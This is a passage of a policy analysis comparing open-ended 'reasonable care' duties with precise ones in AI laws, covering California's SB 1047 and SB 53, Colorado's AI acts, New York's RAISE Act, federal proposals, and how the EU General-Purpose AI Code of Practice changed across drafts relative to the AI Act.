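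Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "reasonable care" made the duty precise, because neither named a test or a score. But assurance depends on what a developer can show about its model, while care depends on how the developer behaved. If a developer runs every test that careful companies use and the results still leave real doubt about whether the model could help someone build a weapon, it has arguably taken reasonable care in its testing but cannot give reasonable assurance. The older wording, "reasonable assurance", therefore left developers with more of the risk that nobody knows how to test a model properly.

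A separate clause partly made up for this. Both versions banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had tested it carefully. But this clause also became weaker. The June text covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm, while the text that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" such harm.

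Other differences between the June text and the final one point in both directions:

| Subject | June 2024 text | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat | Weaker |
| Proof of compliance | Certificate, with a penalty for perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal liability | Slightly weaker |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency and a larger expert board | Probably weaker |
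| Safety protocol | Goes to the Division | Developer publishes a redacted copy | Stronger |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 | Stronger |

The August change of wording can be read as lowering the bar. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more of developers than "reasonable care". It expected the new phrase to bring less rigour about safety but more legal certainty, because reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it. The change can also be read as restating a duty that developers already had. Calvin calls reasonable care the most common standard in existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence), and Brookings agrees that it already applied to AI developers.

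Both readings can be true. If negligence law already required reasonable care, the final bill did not oblige developers to be any more careful than before, whereas the June text probably did. The final bill did add ways of checking on them. It required developers to publish a safety protocol, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, none of which negligence law requires. These duties were fairly precise, and they survived the amendments.

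Brookings considered a different amendment, requested by the AI developer Anthropic, the most significant. According to Brookings, it meant that California's attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final text is slightly stronger. It allows civil penalties for a violation that injures one person or damages property, which is far short of critical harm, and it lists injunctions separately, without requiring harm first. But Calvin notes that Californian courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. A developer with a careless protocol would therefore have faced little legal risk if no accident had happened.

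The amendments also bear on the argument that vague wording wins votes. Opponents had claimed that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe, and Brookings thinks this false claim probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed a clearer standard of care among the amended bill's benefits, in a letter quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Other critics were still dissatisfied, and one asked in SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* who would evaluate "reasonable care". The concessions may have won votes in the legislature, which passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

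### How a court decides what care requires

A judge or jury decides whether a defendant took reasonable care, usually after harm has occurred. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis of a later AI bill, lists what a claimant must prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, and the breach caused the claimant's injury. Breach may be the hardest of these to prove in an AI case.

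Courts often start with custom, meaning what other companies in the business do. They treat it as evidence of care, but not as conclusive. In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. SB 1047 took the same approach. It directed courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models, but made this factor "relevant but not conclusive". There are only a handful of such developers, so they would set their own duty if a court relied on custom alone.

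Expert witnesses help courts judge technical matters, such as whether a test for biological-weapons skills was adequate. Statutes can also help define reasonable care. If a company breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, many American courts treat the breach as negligence in itself, while California courts presume negligence. Obeying the statute does not usually prove that the company took reasonable care, because a statute may set only a minimum.

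Hand also proposed a formula, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent an accident that would cause $50 billion of damage. If the probability of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 million and the developer should pay for the safeguard. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $5 million and the developer may leave it out. The two sides of the formula are equal at a probability of 1 in 2,500.

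How much the duty requires therefore depends on an estimate that the parties will dispute. A catastrophe of a kind that has never happened leaves no record to count from, so two qualified experts could easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of its probability. They may also disagree about how well the safeguard works. If it would prevent only a third of such accidents, then even at a probability of 1 in 1,000 it saves less than $17 million on average, and the developer no longer has to adopt it under the formula. In a civil case the claimant has to persuade the court, so uncertainty tends to help the developer.

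A precise duty depends on the same kind of estimate, but the legislature makes it once, and a developer cannot reargue it in court. The legislature may have set the limit too leniently, however. Reasonable care is not capped at that limit, so it can require more than a precise duty does. If a developer's model passes the official test, but the developer's own staff have found another way to make it dangerous, the developer has met the precise duty and may still be negligent.

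Liability after the event also works badly for very large losses. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay $50 billion. If the chance of a $50 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, the company's own expected loss is at most $5 million, so it saves money by skipping the $20 million safeguard that the formula requires. Kaplow's doubts about waiting for courts to supply detail are strongest for such losses, because the first precedent might come only after the first catastrophe. Both problems support Brookings' view that the limits on early enforcement weakened SB 1047 more than the new wording did.

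### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly tried to make the duty of reasonable care more definite in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The bill covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or similar opportunities. It required developers of these systems, and businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination.

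The act also listed specific tasks. Unless exempt, a business that used such a system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact at least once a year, notify the people affected and let them appeal against unfavourable decisions. If it did these things, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The act also referred to outside documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A business that found and corrected its own violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with that framework or another recognised one.

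Suppose a bank's software refused loans to older applicants more often than to equally creditworthy younger ones. If the bank had completed its assessments and sent its notices, it would have started any case brought by the attorney general with the presumption in its favour. The bank would have gained this advantage whether or not those tasks reduced discrimination, which is the danger that Edelman's work on American employers describes. But the attorney general could rebut the presumption and add requirements by regulation. The presumption also applied only in the attorney general's cases, so the bank could not have used it against a customer who sued under existing discrimination law.

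The original act never took effect, so nobody learned how this would work in practice. The legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The replacement dropped the duty of care. A law firm's summary, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), describes the change as removing "vague standards" and governance requirements.

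The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced them with duties that are easier to check. From 1 January 2027, developers must document a system's intended uses and known limitations. Businesses must tell people when such a system will influence a decision about them, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and keep records for three years. Some wording is still open-ended, since a business must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general must give a business 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before suing. That rule lasts until 2030, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official page on the act.

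The new act made Colorado's duties more precise but also less demanding. The attorney general could check whether the bank had sent its notices and offered a human review, but could not use the act to argue that the bank had been careless about discrimination. Older discrimination laws would still apply.

The new act also defers some detail to the attorney general, who must write rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that several provisions went beyond the statute. If that is right, the deferred detail is restoring some of the law's force, though the Chamber has an interest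 in describing the rules as excessive. Crenshaw also reports that the department intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The Chamber wants a grace period of at least a year because the final rules will appear so late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act, but the October draft kept the January start date.

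### Disclosure in California and New York

California also moved towards duties that are easier to check. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened experts to propose a policy for the most capable models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In September 2025 he signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not impose a general duty to take reasonable care or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

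A breach of SB 53 should be easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care. The attorney general can compare what a developer did with what it promised in its own framework, without calling experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But the developer decides how much to promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little. SB 53's penalties are also smaller, capped at $1 million per violation. For a first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

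New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the act as enacted, with a date of 1 January 2027. New York kept one stricter detail, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

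In all three states, lawmakers gave up an open-ended duty about harm and settled for more exact duties about documents and procedures. This counts against the assumption that a precise duty is stronger than a duty of reasonable care. It also gives some support to the defenders' point that the alternative to reasonable care is rarely a strict, precise duty. But three states are a small sample, and their decisions were not independent, since New York copied much of California's text.

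### Could ignoring the EU's Code count as negligence?

An open-ended duty can take its content from documents that its drafters never mentioned, including foreign ones. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that American courts could treat a company's failure to implement the EU's Code as a lack of reasonable care. They predicted that judges would eventually award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against companies that refused to sign the Code. If they are right, a voluntary European document could have legal force in the United States without any American legislature voting for it.

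Part of the argument is sound. American courts regularly admit safety codes and industry standards, even voluntary ones, as evidence of what a careful company would do. The Code could help show that a precaution was known and affordable, particularly if a company's competitors were already taking it. That evidence would help a claimant argue, as in the tugboat case, that the company should have adopted an available safeguard.

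But Nemitz and Oueslati cite no case in which a court has gone as far as they suggest, and a claimant would face several obstacles:

- **Admissibility:** A judge might exclude the Code. In lawsuits over medicines, American courts have often kept out evidence of foreign regulators' decisions because it could confuse the jury.
- **Equivalent precautions:** A company that declines to sign may take equally good precautions of its own, so refusing to sign is weak evidence of carelessness.
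- **Causation:** The claimant has to show that a measure in the Code would have prevented the injury. Nemitz and Oueslati partly accept this, since they say their argument is strongest where compliance would have avoided the harm.
- **Punitive damages:** California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Choosing another lawful way to comply with a European law falls well short of that.

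The Code could therefore plausibly become one piece of evidence among many, but a court is much less likely to treat ignoring it as negligence in itself. Companies can also use such documents in their own defence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will rely on AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, even though Colorado has dropped that duty from its AI law. A demanding code would raise what courts expect of every developer, but careless developers could cite a lax one as evidence that they took reasonable care.

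### The federal bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed relying more on a regulator than on courts. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their effect would therefore depend largely on what the regulator considered dangerous.

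The proposals differ in what happens if the regulator does little. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a passive regulator would leave developers with few new constraints. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a developer could not release one while the regulator delayed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Injured people would then have a claim even if the regulator were weak, but most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

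## What was lost and gained as the Code was drafted

The experts who wrote the EU's Code published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. They also explained many of their changes. Readers can therefore trace a duty through each version and see whether it became weaker after the Act had passed. Between the first draft and the final text, some duties became weaker, some became stricter, and several did both.

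### Who took part

The AI Office chose the 13 experts, who served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, partly for their lack of financial interests. The other participants could comment on the drafts, but they had only 14 days for the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), 27 days, over Christmas and the New Year, for its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and 19 days for its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They published no fourth draft for comment, so most participants first saw the changes made after March in the finished *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

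The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers throughout the drafting. When the third draft appeared, the European Commission announced more workshops for providers and for representatives of the member states. It added that the chairs planned to invite firms that build on the models and civil society groups to separate sessions.

| Item | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
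|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Promised, but none written | More than 60, many with numerical targets | None | None |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for some risks, under set conditions | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless a similar model is already safe or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four, plus a search for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
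| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Detailed procedures with deadlines | No retaliation | No retaliation, as one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Security level | None fixed | Protection against well-resourced criminals and insiders | The same, plus higher goals | Company sets a goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders |
| Public disclosure | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |
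| Copyright | Some firm duties, some "reasonable" or "best efforts" | More detail, mostly "reasonable" or "best efforts" | Shorter, with a new ban on bypassing paywalls | Several "efforts" become firm duties, but checks on other parties' datasets disappear |

### Performance indicators

The experts first planned to attach key performance indicators to the Code's measures, so that a company and the AI Office could both tell whether the company had carried them out. They wrote none for the first draft, citing a lack of time, but the second draft had more than 60. Some required only that a document exist, while others set numerical targets. For the highest risk tier, 80 percent of a company's model evaluations had to be state of the art. Larger companies had to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety work.

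The third draft removed every indicator, and the experts told participants not to expect any in the final text. Their main reason was that companies could meet the numbers without doing better work. For example, a company with six state-of-the-art evaluations out of ten would miss a target of 80 percent. If it dropped three of the weaker tests, six out of seven would be state of the art and it would pass, but it would know less about its model. The experts also rejected an indicator that compared the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities with the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project. They thought it did not suit the size and structure of many companies and would not guarantee good tests.

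This is a reasonable objection to those particular numbers, but the experts could have replaced them with something better, such as a list of tests that every model must undergo. Without any numbers, the AI Office has to argue about whether an evaluation was adequate, when it might have been able to point to a missed target. The third draft was still precise in some other places. It required evaluation results to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading journal, and it gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

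A fixed timetable for reassessing models also disappeared for a while. The second draft required companies to reassess each model at least every six months. The third replaced this with more flexible triggers, to avoid unnecessary work. The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues restored a six-month cycle for updating the reports on a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

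### External evaluation before release

An outside evaluator can catch errors that a company has missed or has an interest in overlooking. The first draft required "sufficient" independent testing before release, by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators. This requirement was less strict than it sounds, because it fell under a general commitment that applied only "as appropriate", and the experts were still asking participants when such testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

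According to the notes in the second draft, providers objected that there were few qualified assessors and that a duty to use outside assessors could turn into an approval requirement. Others wanted mandatory testing. The experts compromised by requiring an outside assessor for a risk only if a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on sale, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own staff.

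The third draft reversed the default by requiring a company to obtain an external assessment unless its model counted as sufficiently safe. In a dispute, a company that wants to skip the assessment therefore has to justify an exception. The experts also worried about the exception for models similar to existing ones. They wrote that a broad definition of similarity could open "a big loop-hole", so they drafted a narrower one and asked for criticism.

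Mandatory external assessment was still fiercely contested that month, according to the think tank interface (2025), which argued that the Code needed it. Providers had a legal argument against it. The AI Act does not itself provide for such audits, as the news site The Decoder had pointed out about the first draft. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing.

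The final Code kept the duty to obtain external evaluation. According to the online article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt only if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A developer whose new model is clearly more capable than anything on the market will find the first exemption hard to use, so the duty applies most strongly where the danger is least understood. The second exemption is more worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce. The final duty is also narrower, since it concerns tests of the model, whereas the third draft called for outsiders to assess systemic risk more broadly.

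### Fundamental rights and the lawmakers' letter

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft listed five, but only because the experts moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight. The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list. Companies had to consider it and other risks to fundamental rights, such as loss of privacy, only "as appropriate".

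The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides of the argument that followed. It includes negative effects on fundamental rights, which suggests that companies must assess them. But it requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A weak model can reject job applicants unfairly just as a strong one can, so discrimination arguably fails that condition. Critics can answer that a bias in one very capable model may spread to thousands of products built on it, a point made in the second draft.

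In late March 2025, several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They said Parliament and Council had intended risks to fundamental rights and democracy to count as systemic risks, which providers must assess and reduce. They called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice.

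The lawmakers' letter overstated the change in one respect. Under the third draft, a company still had to select any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, if the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. But each company judged for itself what was foreseeable, and most could easily have concluded that nothing was. The lawmakers could also testify to what they had meant, but a court would start from the words they had passed, including those about high-impact capabilities.

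The final Code partly reversed this change. It kept the third draft's four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to look for others, starting from a list of risk types that includes fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Signatories must therefore consider fundamental rights, though they may still decide that their models pose no systemic risk of that type. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but civil society groups had made the same complaint, and the experts did not say whose argument persuaded them.

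### Security

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In the first draft, the experts set no level of protection and asked participants which standards to use. In the second, they chose Security Level 3 on a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can withstand well-resourced criminal groups and disloyal employees. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop governments. The experts said they named a level because participants wanted more concrete duties, and they encouraged companies that expected attacks by governments to meet a higher one.

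The third draft turned the encouragement into a commitment. Companies had to reach at least Level 3 or its equivalent and work towards higher levels. The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues dropped the commitment to work towards higher levels. Each signatory now defines its own security goal, which must cover insiders, non-government outsiders, and any other attackers it expects. The AI Office could still argue that the developer of a very capable model should expect a government to try to steal it. But it would have to win that argument, whereas under the third draft it could have asked how far the company had got towards Level 4.

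The final Code is still firmer on security than the first draft, which mentioned screening for insider threats as one possible safeguard but did not define which attackers a company had to be able to stop. There was also a practical reason to be cautious about the higher levels. The third draft gave an example of a risk tier that would require Level 4 protection, and said that such protection did not yet exist.

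### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to learn that a company has skipped a test or ignored a result. Of the Code's drafts, the second had the most detailed rules for protecting them. It required companies with more than 50 employees to set up confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Much of this repeated a 2019 EU directive on whistleblowing, so the experts could shorten it without releasing companies from their legal duties.

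The third draft replaced the procedures with a promise not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks, and to remind workers every year of the AI Office's mailbox if one existed. This added to the directive, which protects people who report breaches of the law, because a worker may believe that a model is dangerous without knowing whether its developer has broken any rule. The directive also did not cover breaches of the AI Act until August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models started.

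The Code's text on retaliation against whistleblowers became shorter and weaker during drafting. The final version has no separate commitment on it. Companies must promote a healthy risk culture, and non-retaliation is one of several examples of what that means. A company that punished a whistleblower would find it hard to claim that its culture was healthy, but it could point to the other examples in its defence.

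### Public disclosure

The requirements for public disclosure weakened at every step. The first draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and the safety reports on their models. The second let them publish similar documents instead, such as the model cards that most developers already release. The third required them to publish only information necessary for assessing and reducing risk, and the final Code requires only summaries, again only where necessary.

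In a note in the second draft, the experts linked the first of these changes to complaints from providers that publication was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The experts said they had responded by letting providers remove sensitive commercial information where its value to society was small. But the first draft had already allowed that in almost the same words, so the real concession was the option to publish a model card.

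The AI Office still receives the full documents, but outsiders such as researchers, journalists and competitors are less able to check whether a company's risk tiers are lax, or whether the Office has questioned them. According to the critics' theory, such outside scrutiny keeps a company's own procedures from passing as compliance.

### Copyright

The copyright duties developed differently from the safety duties. The first draft already required companies to use only web crawlers (programs that collect pages) that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can refuse access. Companies had to make only "best efforts" to respect other ways of reserving rights, and they had to take "reasonable measures" to avoid pirate sites.

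The third draft strengthened some duties and weakened others. It banned companies from bypassing paywalls and required small firms, which the second draft had exempted, to accept complaints. But companies no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy, only to consider doing so. They also had to do less to check datasets obtained from others. Under the second draft, they had to make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances about lawful access and, if these were insufficient, to examine random samples. Under the third, they only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt.

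The final copyright chapter made several of the softer phrases firm. Signatories will exclude sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers, and will comply with other widely adopted machine-readable ways of reserving rights. They will also build in safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training material, where the third draft had asked for "reasonable efforts" against memorisation. This is a clear gain for authors and publishers, because a company whose crawler ignores a widely adopted opt-out signal can no longer defend itself by saying it tried its best, as it could have under the third draft.

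The final version of the copyright chapter dropped the duty to check datasets collected by others. A company must keep its own crawler away from pirate sites, but it does not specifically promise to ask whether a dataset it gets from someone else came from such a site. General copyright law still applies to that data.

### Shorter text and weaker duties

The first draft had 22 measures, the second 21 commitments, the third 18 and the final Code 12. These totals are a poor guide to strictness, because the experts merged duties and moved detail into appendices. Comparing what each version allows is more useful. The requirements became weaker if a company could do something under the new version that would have breached the old one; otherwise, the experts only tidied the text.

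| Change | Draft | Experts' reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report is due at release, no longer before it | Second | Providers feared an approval requirement | Weaker |
| Safety report need not match the one used internally | Second | Too onerous, and lawyers might discourage frank research | Weaker |
| Risk tiers need not follow a scale shared by all companies | Third | It conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers | Weaker |
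| No separate duty to make evaluations easy for others to run | Third | Other duties already covered it | Mostly tidying |
| At least one worked-out scenario for each risk | Third | Participants wanted a clearer process | Stricter |
| Minimum qualifications for evaluation teams | Third | To guide both internal and external assessors | Stricter |

The shared scale may have been the most important of these losses. The second draft called for it only "where possible", but it would have let the AI Office compare two companies' limits and ask why one was more lenient. Without it, each company measures its models against limits defined in its own terms.

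What was lost or gained also depends on which draft the final Code is compared with. It is much less precise than the second draft, which was the most detailed. Since the first draft, it gained a defined set of attackers to guard against, clear conditions for external evaluation and firmer copyright duties, but became weaker on disclosure, whistleblowers and discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered the third draft considerably diluted since the first, but found that it made external assessment harder for companies to avoid than before.

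### Whether industry shaped the changes

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, published an investigation of the drafting based on lobbying papers and interviews with participants. They concluded that large technology companies had privileged access and used it to get a weaker Code. Providers could discuss the text with the chairs in their own workshops, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they could do little more than submit questions and vote on them.

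The Commission's own documents confirm that the workshops took place, so the unequal access is not in doubt. But access alone does not prove influence, and both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. The experts' notes are better evidence, because the experts had no obvious reason to exaggerate the companies' role. In four notes in the safety part of the second draft, the experts mention providers' concerns about external assessment, the timing of safety reports, publication, and estimates of the computing power used in training. In all four cases, the new text gave the providers at least part of what they wanted.

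Other participants also won changes. The same draft gained detailed whistleblower procedures after requests from various stakeholders, and a named security level after calls for more concrete duties. The whistleblower procedures did not last, and the security level led to a stricter commitment in the third draft that the final text softened. Both cases fit the critics' claim that companies can outlast their opponents, but two cases are too few to establish it. Nobody can calculate from the drafts how often each side prevailed, because many notes in the third draft cite only "stakeholder feedback" and the drafts don't give the number of submissions from companies.

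The experts described their work as a search for compromise between providers, civil society and others. They also defended flexibility on its merits, writing in the second draft that a fixed list of safeguards could become outdated or even do harm as the technology changed. Providers accused of weakening the rules replied that they were resisting additions to the law. They had an arguable case on publication and external testing, since the Act does not expressly require either for every model. Their case is weaker on discrimination, where the lawmakers thought the Code was removing something from the Act.

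### Refusal to sign as leverage

Companies also had influence because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign it. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the Code in its existing form. Kent Walker, who held a similar post at Google, called the Code a step in the wrong direction and objected to its provisions on copyright and outside testing. Bloomberg reported in April that the US government had also opposed the draft, in a letter to the Commission from its mission to the EU.

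Such a threat gives drafters a choice between a stricter text with fewer signatories and a softer one with more. It works best when the Act is hard to enforce without the Code. If the AI Office could easily prove a breach from the Act's general wording, a company would gain little by staying outside the Code, and the drafters could risk ignoring its threat. In early 2025 nobody knew how the Office would apply that wording, and its power to fine providers was more than a year away.

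This explanation only partly fits the drafts. The third draft, which came after the companies' warnings, dropped the performance indicators and the compulsory assessment of discrimination but tightened external assessment and security. The final text, which came after the American letter, softened security and disclosure but strengthened the copyright duties. Meta refused to sign it anyway. Google signed even though the Code still contained both duties that Walker had singled out. The experts may therefore have been able to insist on more than the threats suggested.

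## Does the finished Code ask for more or less than the AI Act?

The Code's safety chapter is 40 pages long, while the four duties it explains take up about 120 words in Article 55(1) of the Act. The chapter's length doesn't show that it demands more than the Act, because much of it requires companies to set their own limits. The Act's duties are short partly because governments disagreed in 2023 about whether the law should regulate AI models or only their uses.

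### From Parliament's text to Article 55(1)

The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. Parliament voted to add some in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its amendments included an Article 28b on foundation models, then the name for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

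Before release, the provider of a foundation model would have had to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to document the risks it could not remove, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

These duties were broad but imprecise. The first three contained the word "appropriate" six times, and none named a test or a limit. Another required developers to use technical standards to save energy, but it would have had no force until somebody published those standards. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, an analysis from a Brussels think tank, called the new duties a positive step but said they lacked detail and would rely heavily on standards, benchmarks and Commission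 guidelines. Parliament had therefore deferred much of the content before the governments began negotiating over it.

In the negotiations that followed, the EU institutions agreed on a tiered approach with stricter controls for the most powerful models, as ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported. Italy, France and Germany then broke with that plan. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both developed such models, had pressed for lighter rules. The three governments' informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

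The mandatory part was small. Developers would have had to write a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results, and make it available. A governance body could have checked the cards, but nobody would have faced sanctions at first. Sanctions could have followed only if developers repeatedly left breaches uncorrected during an observation period, and only after an impact assessment.

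The three governments had wanted a code in place of legal duties. The final Act rejected most of this plan but kept the code. The Act has two tiers, its duties bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, and the Commission can fine providers that breach them. The code explains these duties in detail, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 117* describes it as a "central tool" for compliance.

Article 55(1) covers fewer models than Parliament's Article 28b, and it no longer mentions independent experts, interpretability or the environment. But unlike Article 28b, it mentions the reporting of serious incidents, protection of the physical infrastructure, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Code, which experts wrote, later restored independent evaluation. The Digital Omnibus has since left the main obligations for general-purpose models generally unchanged,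 according to a guide by the law firm CMS (2026).

### The four duties beside the Code

The table sets each duty, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, beside the measures in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | What the Code adds | What the signatory still decides |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Valid, reproducible tests, run by qualified staff and usually by outsiders too | Which tests to run |
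| (b) "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | Four compulsory risks, written limits, a ban on proceeding if risk is unacceptable, and a Model Report | Where the limits lie and how large the safety margin is |
| (c) Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report | How much detail suits the incident |
| (d) Ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity | A minimum set of attackers and a list of safeguards | Whether to prepare for attacks by governments |

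The gain in precision is clearest for serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The time runs from the day the signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The deadlines can be extended in exceptional circumstances. Otherwise, the Office can check them by comparing dates, although a company might dispute when it became aware of its model's involvement.

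### Duties that the AI Office can check

Measure 4.2 adds the most to the Act's wording. Article 55(1) requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify what happens if mitigation fails. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or recalling the model, and then reassess the risks before going ahead. A signatory that released a model against its own assessment would plainly breach the Code. The measure gives less protection against a signatory that wrongly judges the risks acceptable.

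The Model Report is meant to expose such misjudgements. Under Measure 7.3, it must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the signatory ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can look for problems that a score may not show. For example, a model that refuses to answer some questions will get a low score even if it could have answered them correctly.

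Five samples are not many. If refusals spoiled one answer in ten, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

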